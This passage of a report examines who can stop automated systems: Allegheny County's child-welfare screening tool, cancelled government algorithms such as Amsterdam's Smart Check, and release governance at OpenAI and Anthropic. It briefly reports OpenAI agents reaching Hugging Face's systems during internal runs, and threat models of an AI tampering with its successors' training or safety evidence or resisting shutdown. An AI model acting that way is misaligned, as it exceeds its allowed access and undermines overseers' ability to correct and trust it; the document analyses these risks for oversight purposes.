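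Some workers deliberately tried to reduce racial disparities, while others reduced them unintentionally. A supervisor told the researchers that the narrower racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome." But five of the nine screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for racial bias in the reports and the county's records. Workers also discounted high scores that seemed to come from a family's long history with public agencies, which is more common among Black families. One screener had a report about a child who was already in custody, and the family's history produced a score of 20 even though there was little point in investigating the home.

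### Why would a supervisor accept a score they disagree with?

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the tool was introduced. Workers described monthly meetings where the department's analytics team discussed how often workers had overridden mandatory investigations. None knew of an official limit on overrides, but they sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor believed somebody was checking whether staff sent most of the high-risk reports to an investigator. Some workers admitted they occasionally opened an investigation against their own judgment.

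Cheng and colleagues estimated that supervisors dismissed 21 percent of reports labeled mandatory in the early years, while De-Arteaga and colleagues estimated 34 percent. The studies covered different periods and excluded different cases, but in both, supervisors regularly used their power to override the tool. The interviews suggest that doing so was a burden, because each override required a written explanation and could come up at the next meeting. Supervisors were less independent than the formal rule implies, though nobody in the study described anything like the threat of being fired at NaviHealth.

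The written explanations were also supposed to give the tool's maintainers feedback, but workers said they rarely got a useful reply. Replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers gave up. Workers also had trouble disputing scores because the county had deliberately told them little about how the model worked, fearing that they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners made a game of guessing scores, and reran reports with one relative left out to see what changed. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

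The study had only 13 participants, all from one office, so it can't show how common these experiences were. In its 2024 paper, the county reports the complaints fairly and promises screeners better training and feedback on whether their overrides improve or worsen decisions. That could help screeners, but it has analysts review the screeners' judgment without giving screeners equivalent power over the analysts' model.

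Staff elsewhere may feel freer to ignore a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzed verbatim transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they usually kept their decision and blamed the algorithm for relying on old data or missing context. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool.

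### A randomized trial in Colorado

There is good evidence that a tool like this can protect children when staff are free to ignore it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681 in a county that Allegheny officials identify as Larimer County, Colorado. Vaithianathan and colleagues had built the tool there too, and it also scored the risk of removal from 1 to 20. Teams of about five social workers decided each morning which reports to investigate. They could consult the score for a random set of families, and did so in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

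Children in the group with access to the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more of the high scorers. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family with a long history. Grimon and Mills estimate that automatically following the algorithm, or requiring teams to investigate high scores, would have worked less well. They couldn't test either policy directly, because deciding by algorithm alone was legally and practically impossible.

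The trial's result matters to anyone who could veto a screening tool, because switching off a useful one could leave some children in danger. But the result may not apply to Allegheny, where most decisions involve one screener and one supervisor. A high score also sets the default there, so the trial is better evidence for an optional score than for Allegheny's policy.

### Civil rights objections and the county's replies

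Critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center object that the tool relies on data collected mostly about poor people. Families who pay for private therapy appear less often in the county's records than those who use public services. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published a critique of the values built into the tool's design. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarizes their analysis as finding that the tool led to higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The disability finding is plausible because the model uses behavioral health records. Not all of these records raise the score, though. Kawakami and colleagues report a small positive weight for substance abuse and a small negative one for neurotic disorders.

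By early 2023 the U.S. Justice Department was also scrutinizing the tool over possible discrimination against people with disabilities.

The county replies that its critics often misunderstand the tool. It has pointed out that under the first version, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. On race, it mainly argues that disparities shrank after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse (2026) found smaller gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. According to the county's summary, an earlier version of that study estimated that the tool reduced the gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

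The county has called this work independent, but Rittenhouse's two co-authors, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, were on the team that built the tool. Stanford's second evaluation was more independent of the developers. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the evaluation found a 32 percent smaller racial gap in investigations and no remaining gap in removals, though the county's table marks neither reduction as statistically significant. The evaluators compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from a period that included the first year of the pandemic, which made it hard to isolate the tool's effect. The county also cites the Colorado trial, but Black children were only 4 percent of its sample, and Grimon and Mills themselves urge caution about the results for that group.

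Both sides could be right. The county compares staff who have the tool with staff who don't, while the critics mostly examine what the tool itself recommends. A biased recommendation can still improve on biased human decisions, especially if people correct some of the bias. But in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the overall racial gap was almost the same before and after the county introduced the tool.

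### What an override leaves in place

Allegheny's screeners and supervisors often have enough information to see that a score is wrong for a particular family, and supervisors have the authority to override it. These overrides do real good, but they don't automatically change later scores.

Screeners described parents in custody disputes who repeatedly report each other. The model treats repeated reports as a sign of risk, so each new accusation can raise the score. A supervisor who recognizes the pattern can dismiss a report, but the score will also count the next call, which a different supervisor may handle. Someone with a veto could stop the county from using the model until its developers found a way to handle such reports.

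Many screeners think their job is to judge whether a child is safe now, whereas the tool estimates the chance of removal over two years. In 2018 a deputy director of the department attributed their reluctance partly to a lack of trust in the score. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they objected to the prediction itself. Overriding scores doesn't change what the tool predicts, because the department's leadership chooses the target. Leadership also sets the default, the score threshold for "mandatory" investigations. Supervisors rejected hundreds of these investigations in the tool's first years. The threshold was still 18 in 2024, though the county had exempted households with only older teenagers.

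A veto would have mattered most during the fault of 2016 and 2017. If an analyst had noticed the false zeros a few months after launch and had the power to veto the tool, they could have taken the scores off the screen until a programmer fixed the queries. The screeners would then have gone back to reading the records themselves, as they had until July 2016. The decision would not have been obvious, because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones and still somewhat useful for judging risk.

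## When public agencies drop an automated system, who makes them do it?

Robodebt ended when the Australian government was about to lose in court, and Michigan's director switched off the automatic fraud findings four months after a lawsuit began. Both cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so they may not show what agencies usually do. Two research teams have compiled larger collections of abandoned systems. In most of these cases, the agency made the final decision itself, but very often journalists, campaigners or lawyers were already putting pressure on it.

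### Sixty-one cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The team, from the Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news stories, government documents and websites. By September 2020 they had found 61 systems. They also interviewed 23 people for 12 detailed case studies.

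For each of the 61 systems they noted every factor that seemed to have contributed to the decision:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
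| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| A company withdrew its product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

These counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, because the same system can appear under effectiveness, protest and media investigation. Agencies therefore did not necessarily stop the 31 systems in the first row on their own initiative. That row includes doubts from politicians as well as officials, and it doesn't show who raised them first. Effectiveness is also a convenient reason to give, because an agency can say its software didn't work well enough without admitting that its critics were right about discrimination.

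Of the 43 systems that governments cancelled after starting work on them, 31 (72 percent) were already in use. Governments cancelled another nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition.

Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. At least four systems had both, and at most 13 had neither. Any system that an agency stopped because its own staff wanted to is most likely among those 13, though protest may have played a part in some of those cases too.

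In nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action," a city council had banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. These bans were political decisions, and no judge had to find a system unlawful.

### When the owner chooses to stop

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics had wanted to end, including company products such as chatbots and hiring software. They built a timeline for each from news reports, court documents and social media posts. By the time they wrote, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place, and 16 were still in use.

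In most of the 24 cases, the organization that built or used the system chose to end it. But the researchers define abandonment as a decision from above that usually follows "calls from below", and their timelines include many such calls. Owners were much more likely to act on public criticism than on complaints they settled privately. Few owners publicly explained why they had stopped.

Consumer products were also dropped faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know the software existed. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it, so only insiders could have objected during that time.

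When an owner refused to stop, opponents could go to court, which was slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement. In the Netherlands, the social affairs ministry had used SyRI (System Risk Indication) since 2014 to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 a court ordered the government to stop, because the way it was allowed to use people's data violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, but they seem to confuse it with the childcare benefits scandal.

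### Did a news story end Oregon's screening tool?

Oregon's child welfare agency also chose to drop its software, and Johnson and colleagues use it as an example of what press coverage can achieve. In 2018 the state's Department of Human Services began showing hotline workers a risk score for families reported for abuse or neglect. Allegheny County's tool inspired the software, but Oregon used only its own child welfare data and added a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias.

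In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on Carnegie Mellon University's research into racial disparities in Allegheny's tool. On May 19, Oregon's deputy director, Lacey Andresen, emailed staff that the hotline would stop using its own tool at the end of June. Johnson and colleagues say the report and the email were two weeks apart, but the dates in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) show a gap of at least 19 days.

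The department still dropped the system quickly, given that it had run for four years and the news story was about a tool in another state. After the story appeared, Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, contacted the department to ask about racial bias. He had raised concerns about the department's algorithms before.

The department gave a different explanation. In *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, Ho and Burke (2022) quote Andresen's email, which cited "extensive analysis". A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, told them that officials had long been considering changing how they handled reports, and that their new process, which many other agencies already used, could not work with the algorithm. He wouldn't say why they had chosen the new process or what disparities had influenced them.

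An agency is unlikely to select a new screening process in three weeks, so the planning probably began before the story. But Sunderland also said that the state had decided only recently to replace the algorithm completely. The story and Wyden's questions may have prompted that decision, or only affected when the state announced it. The published accounts don't mention anyone on the staff arguing years earlier for dropping the tool.

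### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam's case is much better documented. The city gave journalists several versions of its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

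When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 officials began developing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. They wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that uncovered a real problem, and they projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

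Data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The developers chose a type of model that let officials see which facts had raised the score.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment.

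### How the bias tests came out

Before the pilot, the city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure bias, officials took the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged and divided it by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version, along with those for another common measure:

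| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners on the first measure, because they were about 30 percent more likely to face a wrongful investigation. It was biased against Dutch people on the second, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. When the real rate of problems differs between groups, a model generally can't satisfy both measures. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

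People with a non-Western nationality fared worst. They were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix this, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had warranted an investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not warranted one. On the old applications, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

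The team had also tested the caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before replacing them with software. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. After the reweighting, the model appeared fairer than the caseworkers on nationality, but Lighthouse found that it had become more biased against parents, whose results the city had not checked.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been informally advising the city, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The city council had no chance to weigh these arguments before the pilot. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start using it on live applications.

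### The pilot and the decision to end it

The pilot ran for several months in 2023 (the sources disagree on the exact dates) and processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model's flags could lead to a real investigation after an employee checked them. Bias came back, but in the opposite direction from the first tests. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

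It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing them. A plausible reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the cases in the training data had warranted a closer look, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the score needed for a flag, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

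The account on the city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. According to that account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account seems more reliable because Lighthouse published its figures and code, although the city supplied the underlying totals. But neither Lighthouse nor the city could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot.

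Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team still wanted to keep it, and thought another 12 months of testing might solve the problem. In early November, de Zwart formally advised the city to give up. Late that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council agreed the following April.

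A politician, Groot Wassink, vetoed Smart Check. The technical staff had found and reported its faults, but they asked for more time, and he turned them down. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure at the time of his decision. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier, and officials knew that reporters already had the model, so he could foresee a scandal over Smart Check.

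The timing made his decision easier. The live test had already finished by September, so he only had to refuse to let it resume, which is closer to blocking a release than to shutting down a system the department depended on. The project had cost about 535,000 euros, a small sum compared with what Robodebt was supposed to save.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was unhappy with the outcome. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had shown to be biased, and he called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. The power to stop software does little for applicants if nobody can require the agency to fix what replaces it.

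### Stops that followed an invited review

Officials can also learn about a fault by asking an outsider to review the system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, while it was trying the system out. The reviewers had no power over the police, but their results helped persuade the state not to adopt PRECOBS. Redden and colleagues recommend inviting such reviews as good practice.

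The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard was already using an algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab to look for welfare fraud when TNO, a research institute, examined the software. TNO found that the same input could produce different results, and that it was hard to check whether the company was following the rules, including those on transparency. Nissewaard stopped using the algorithm because of these findings, according to the government's answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2021).

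An engineer at the company could have found the first fault by running one person's data twice. The municipality's staff may not have been able to do this, and if an agency employs nobody who can test a system, its staff will seldom use their veto in time.

### Who gets asked, and when

Many agencies are in Nissewaard's position. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities, mostly in information technology and innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves and bought it from vendors under purchasing rules written for everything from pencils to school buses.

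Those rules can work as a release gate, because someone has to approve a purchase. But the checks usually start above a certain price, and employees can get cheap or free AI tools without them. A tool's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A free program that summarizes child welfare files could matter far more to a family than an expensive one that schedules road repairs, and a caseworker might start using it before a privacy officer had heard of it.

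When governments build their own systems, developers tend to be involved throughout. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, nearly all in social security. Policymakers and subject experts were less involved than developers, so a developer without the necessary expertise might end up deciding which facts about a person should count as signs of fraud. Users and policymakers often lacked the technical skill to judge the system's limitations and left questions of fairness to the developers.

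This gives technical staff a lot of influence over what a system does, but that isn't the same as being able to refuse to build it. Amsterdam's team couldn't do the reverse either, which was to keep their own model from being dropped. Dankloff and colleagues also found that citizens were absent at every stage.

Public consultation may change little if the agency decides beforehand what kind of answer it can use. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analyzed 22 documents about Allegheny's screening tool, a police surveillance program in Detroit and surveillance rules in Oakland. They argue that agencies turn public input into records such as attendance counts and lists of themes, and that demands not to use a system at all are lost in the process. They mention a public-sector director who said that sharing power "feels a little foreign". They also cite later work by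 Kawakami and colleagues, who had studied Allegheny's screeners, as evidence that power relations within agencies shape a system before consultation begins.

Amsterdam partly fits this argument. The Participation Council asked the city to stop, and the city responded by deleting variables. On its research platform, the city then credited citizens with a "crucial role" in developing the model. The same page records that the council wanted the project to end, so the city had not overlooked the demand, but the council had no power to enforce it.

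### Why quiet stops don't show up in the counts

Both surveys depend on public information, so they are much better at finding some kinds of stops than others. Redden and colleagues deliberately looked for what was easy to find in the public domain. *The Fall of an Algorithm* uses cases selected for having enough published material to build a timeline, many of them from databases of harmful incidents. Journalists and campaigners produce much of that material, so it is unsurprising that they feature in so many of the cases.

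Only three of the 61 systems ended during development, but we can't tell from this whether agencies rarely drop systems at that stage or rarely announce it. Suppose an analyst finds that a planned benefits model relies on unusable data and tells her manager, who drops the project the same week. Nobody outside the agency would hear that the project existed.

Oregon's case suggests there may be many such decisions. Months before the state dropped its screening tool, the same department had paused a second algorithm, for helping decide when foster children could return to their families, because its data were inadequate. The department had also considered three more models but never built them. Ho and Burke mention all four in a few sentences at the end of a story about something else. Even the decision to drop the screening tool was first announced in an internal email, which the Associated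 Press obtained.

Researchers can also miss objections that fail. If the manager ignores the analyst, and nobody traces the model's later mistakes back to it, researchers have nothing to find. The surveys therefore don't show how often insiders objected or how often their objections worked, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The public record can't show how often employees' objections stop a system, because agencies may drop plans quietly. Suppose employees object to a planned system at each of 100 agencies. Forty agencies quietly drop their plans and 60 go ahead. Six of those 60 systems cause scandals, and outsiders force the agencies to stop them. Now suppose only five agencies drop their plans and 95 go ahead, again with six scandals that end the same way. In both cases, the public record would show six cancelled systems, all stopped by outsiders, even though the objections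 worked 40 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

The surveys are still good evidence about systems that have already become controversial. Once an agency is using a system, it seems rarely to stop without outside pressure, especially if it has defended the system in public. The surveys are weak evidence about what a data scientist can achieve in the months before launch, which is probably when an objection disrupts the agency least.

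Redden and colleagues want governments to keep public registers of their automated systems. They also think people should ask how long a cancelled system stayed in use after someone raised concerns, and what it took to stop it. A register could record the answers, along with who objected to the system and who decided to cancel it.

The Netherlands already has a national Algorithm Register. Its entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as "Out of use" and gives September 2023 as its end date. Amsterdam last changed the entry in September 2025, but it still describes the pilot as if it were under way and states that the model picks out suspicious applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. It doesn't mention the results, Groot Wassink's decision or his reasons.

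## Who at the leading AI companies can hold back a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on who decides whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. At both companies, the staff who test the model advise, and executives normally decide. Few people can block a release the chief executive wants. Anthropic requires approval from one other employee as well as the chief executive, and in one situation also from its board and an independent trust. At OpenAI, a board committee can delay a launch.

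These rules are part of the companies' safety frameworks, which deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on threats to human existence or the stability of global systems. Software that falsely accused 20,000 people of fraud, as Michigan's did, would probably trigger neither process.

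### OpenAI's advisers recommend and its leadership decides

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests to estimate whether it has dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them without help. It also considers evidence that takes more time and money to gather, including attempts by experts to misuse the model. No single score determines the conclusion, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment".

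OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for how dangerous a model could be. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards while it is still in development.

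The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. Leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework, and may reject the recommendation. Still, the group members' seniority probably makes them harder to ignore than Palmen was at the Dutch benefits agency.

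OpenAI did not identify the group's members in the 2025 framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A spokesperson said at the time that an employee named Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test requires a named person with defined authority, and a name given only by a spokesperson doesn't quite meet it.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership's decisions. In September 2024, Peters reported in The Verge that OpenAI was turning it into an independent committee with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was no longer a member. The committee can therefore stop a release that Altman wants. But it relies on company leaders to brief it on the safety tests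 for major releases, so it lacks an independent source of information. Australian officials were in a similar position when they relied on another department to tell them how Robodebt would work.

By May 2026 the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that state attorneys general obtained commitments on safety decisions, the narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control. The group counts among these decisions how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the models involved in the mid-2026 break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, so the power it describes extends beyond launches. It also sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising the oversight it should.

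OpenAI's arrangements were also changing in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to cross that threshold, and still cited the existing framework.

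It is less clear what has happened to the staff who do the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, the Safety Advisory Group may have lost some of the people whose work it depends on.

### At Anthropic, two people have to approve

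Anthropic bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that acts as a check on the company.

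The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, puts the policy into practice, and their duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. Since the policy requires both approvals, the officer can presumably block a release by withholding theirs. This would be the closest any employee comes to holding an internal veto in the cases so far.

However, the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who says no, the officer has authority but isn't independent.

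The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and is one of the people who receive complaints that the company has broken it. The knowledge gained from these duties could help the officer recognize a dangerous release, but the officer may also have to assess complaints about their own earlier interpretations.

Risk Reports don't coincide with releases. Suppose Anthropic publishes one in January and has a much more capable model ready in March. When it releases the model, it must publish an analysis of the new risks, but the next full report may not come until July. The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval is therefore probably the more important check in March, and the board may not see a full report covering the model until months after customers start using it.

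### When the board and the Trust must agree

The chief executive and the officer can't approve a Risk Report alone if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it too, so either can refuse the chief executive. In this kind of argument, Anthropic would accept that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but maintain that its own model adds relatively little, because competitors' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

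Deciding whether the rule applies could be difficult. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk. The current policy sets a higher bar, requiring the marginal-risk argument to play "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision might need outside approval, also interprets the policy and so helps determine whether that approval is needed.

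The Trust is more independent than anyone on the staff. According to Anthropic (2026), its trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Anthropic announced in July that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trust added Stubbs in October and describes it as controlling the company's board. The Trust could in principle use that power to push for new executives if it disliked their decisions, but that would be a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. Kahn expects Anthropic's planned stock market listing to put more pressure on this arrangement.

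| | OpenAI | Anthropic, normally | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts | Internal experts, other staff and usually outsiders | The same |
| Release gate | Leadership's approval | Approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Their approval, plus that of the board and the Trust |
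| Final authority | Leadership, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust |
| Can anyone refuse the chief executive? | Yes, the committee | Probably the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, the board or the Trust |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from ten other companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version had internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, approve the company's plan for a model that approached a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework. Microsoft's February 2025 framework left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates.

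In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its models, under which they must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of this rule but point out that it doesn't identify who would decide to shut a model down.

### Do the rules cover models that stay inside the company?

A release gate does not cover a model that only the company uses. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems were running in internal training and tests, so the company could have followed every rule about public launches and still had the same incident.

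OpenAI's rules only partly cover internal use. They require safeguards during development at the Critical threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to the public and "in some cases" internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes precautions at each stage. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them.

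Anthropic says in its policy that an AI system working throughout the company might manipulate the training of its successors, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Risk Reports must therefore cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either because it might act against the company's intentions or because it can automate research. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction.

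Development decisions can also require the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, so the officer may be able to stop a model before anyone uses it. If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks than those it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

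### How an objection reaches the board

Palmen's memo stayed inside one Dutch agency for more than two years. Anthropic's policy would make that less likely, because the chief executive and the officer must send the board and the Trust each Risk Report and the internal feedback on it. A researcher who thinks the tests missed something can say so in that feedback, and the directors should see it. But they normally see it after the decision, when stopping the model would mean reversing an approval.

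At least 200 employees receive the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it under the policy, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. It is still hard for two executives to hide a weak argument from that many readers, but the redactions may remove a passage that an engineer outside the group would have questioned.

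Staff can also report violations of the policy, anonymously if they want to. They can choose among several recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and Anthropic must promptly notify it of any that prove correct and involve a serious safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. This process covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the chief executive followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion would have to rely on the feedback.

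OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee reports among the ways the company detects safety incidents, and provides for response teams that can contain them. It doesn't describe how an individual employee could bring a concern to the Safety and Security Committee, though other company policies may. Any important change to the framework goes to the committee "for oversight". It also goes to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, because that board oversees the company's compliance with European rules.

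### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry had to slow improvement of its most advanced models. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. On September 12 Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported Amodei's position, although Hassabis thought the details still needed work.

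Outside evaluators had already tested models for these companies, but they usually saw only what the company showed them. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the training data, read internal discussions and ask an engineer why a strange result was left out of a report. Such evaluators could give a board information it needs but lacks.

OpenAI signed its first agreements with evaluators in November. It presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and didn't mention Altman's pledge, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He reads this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

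- Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
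- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

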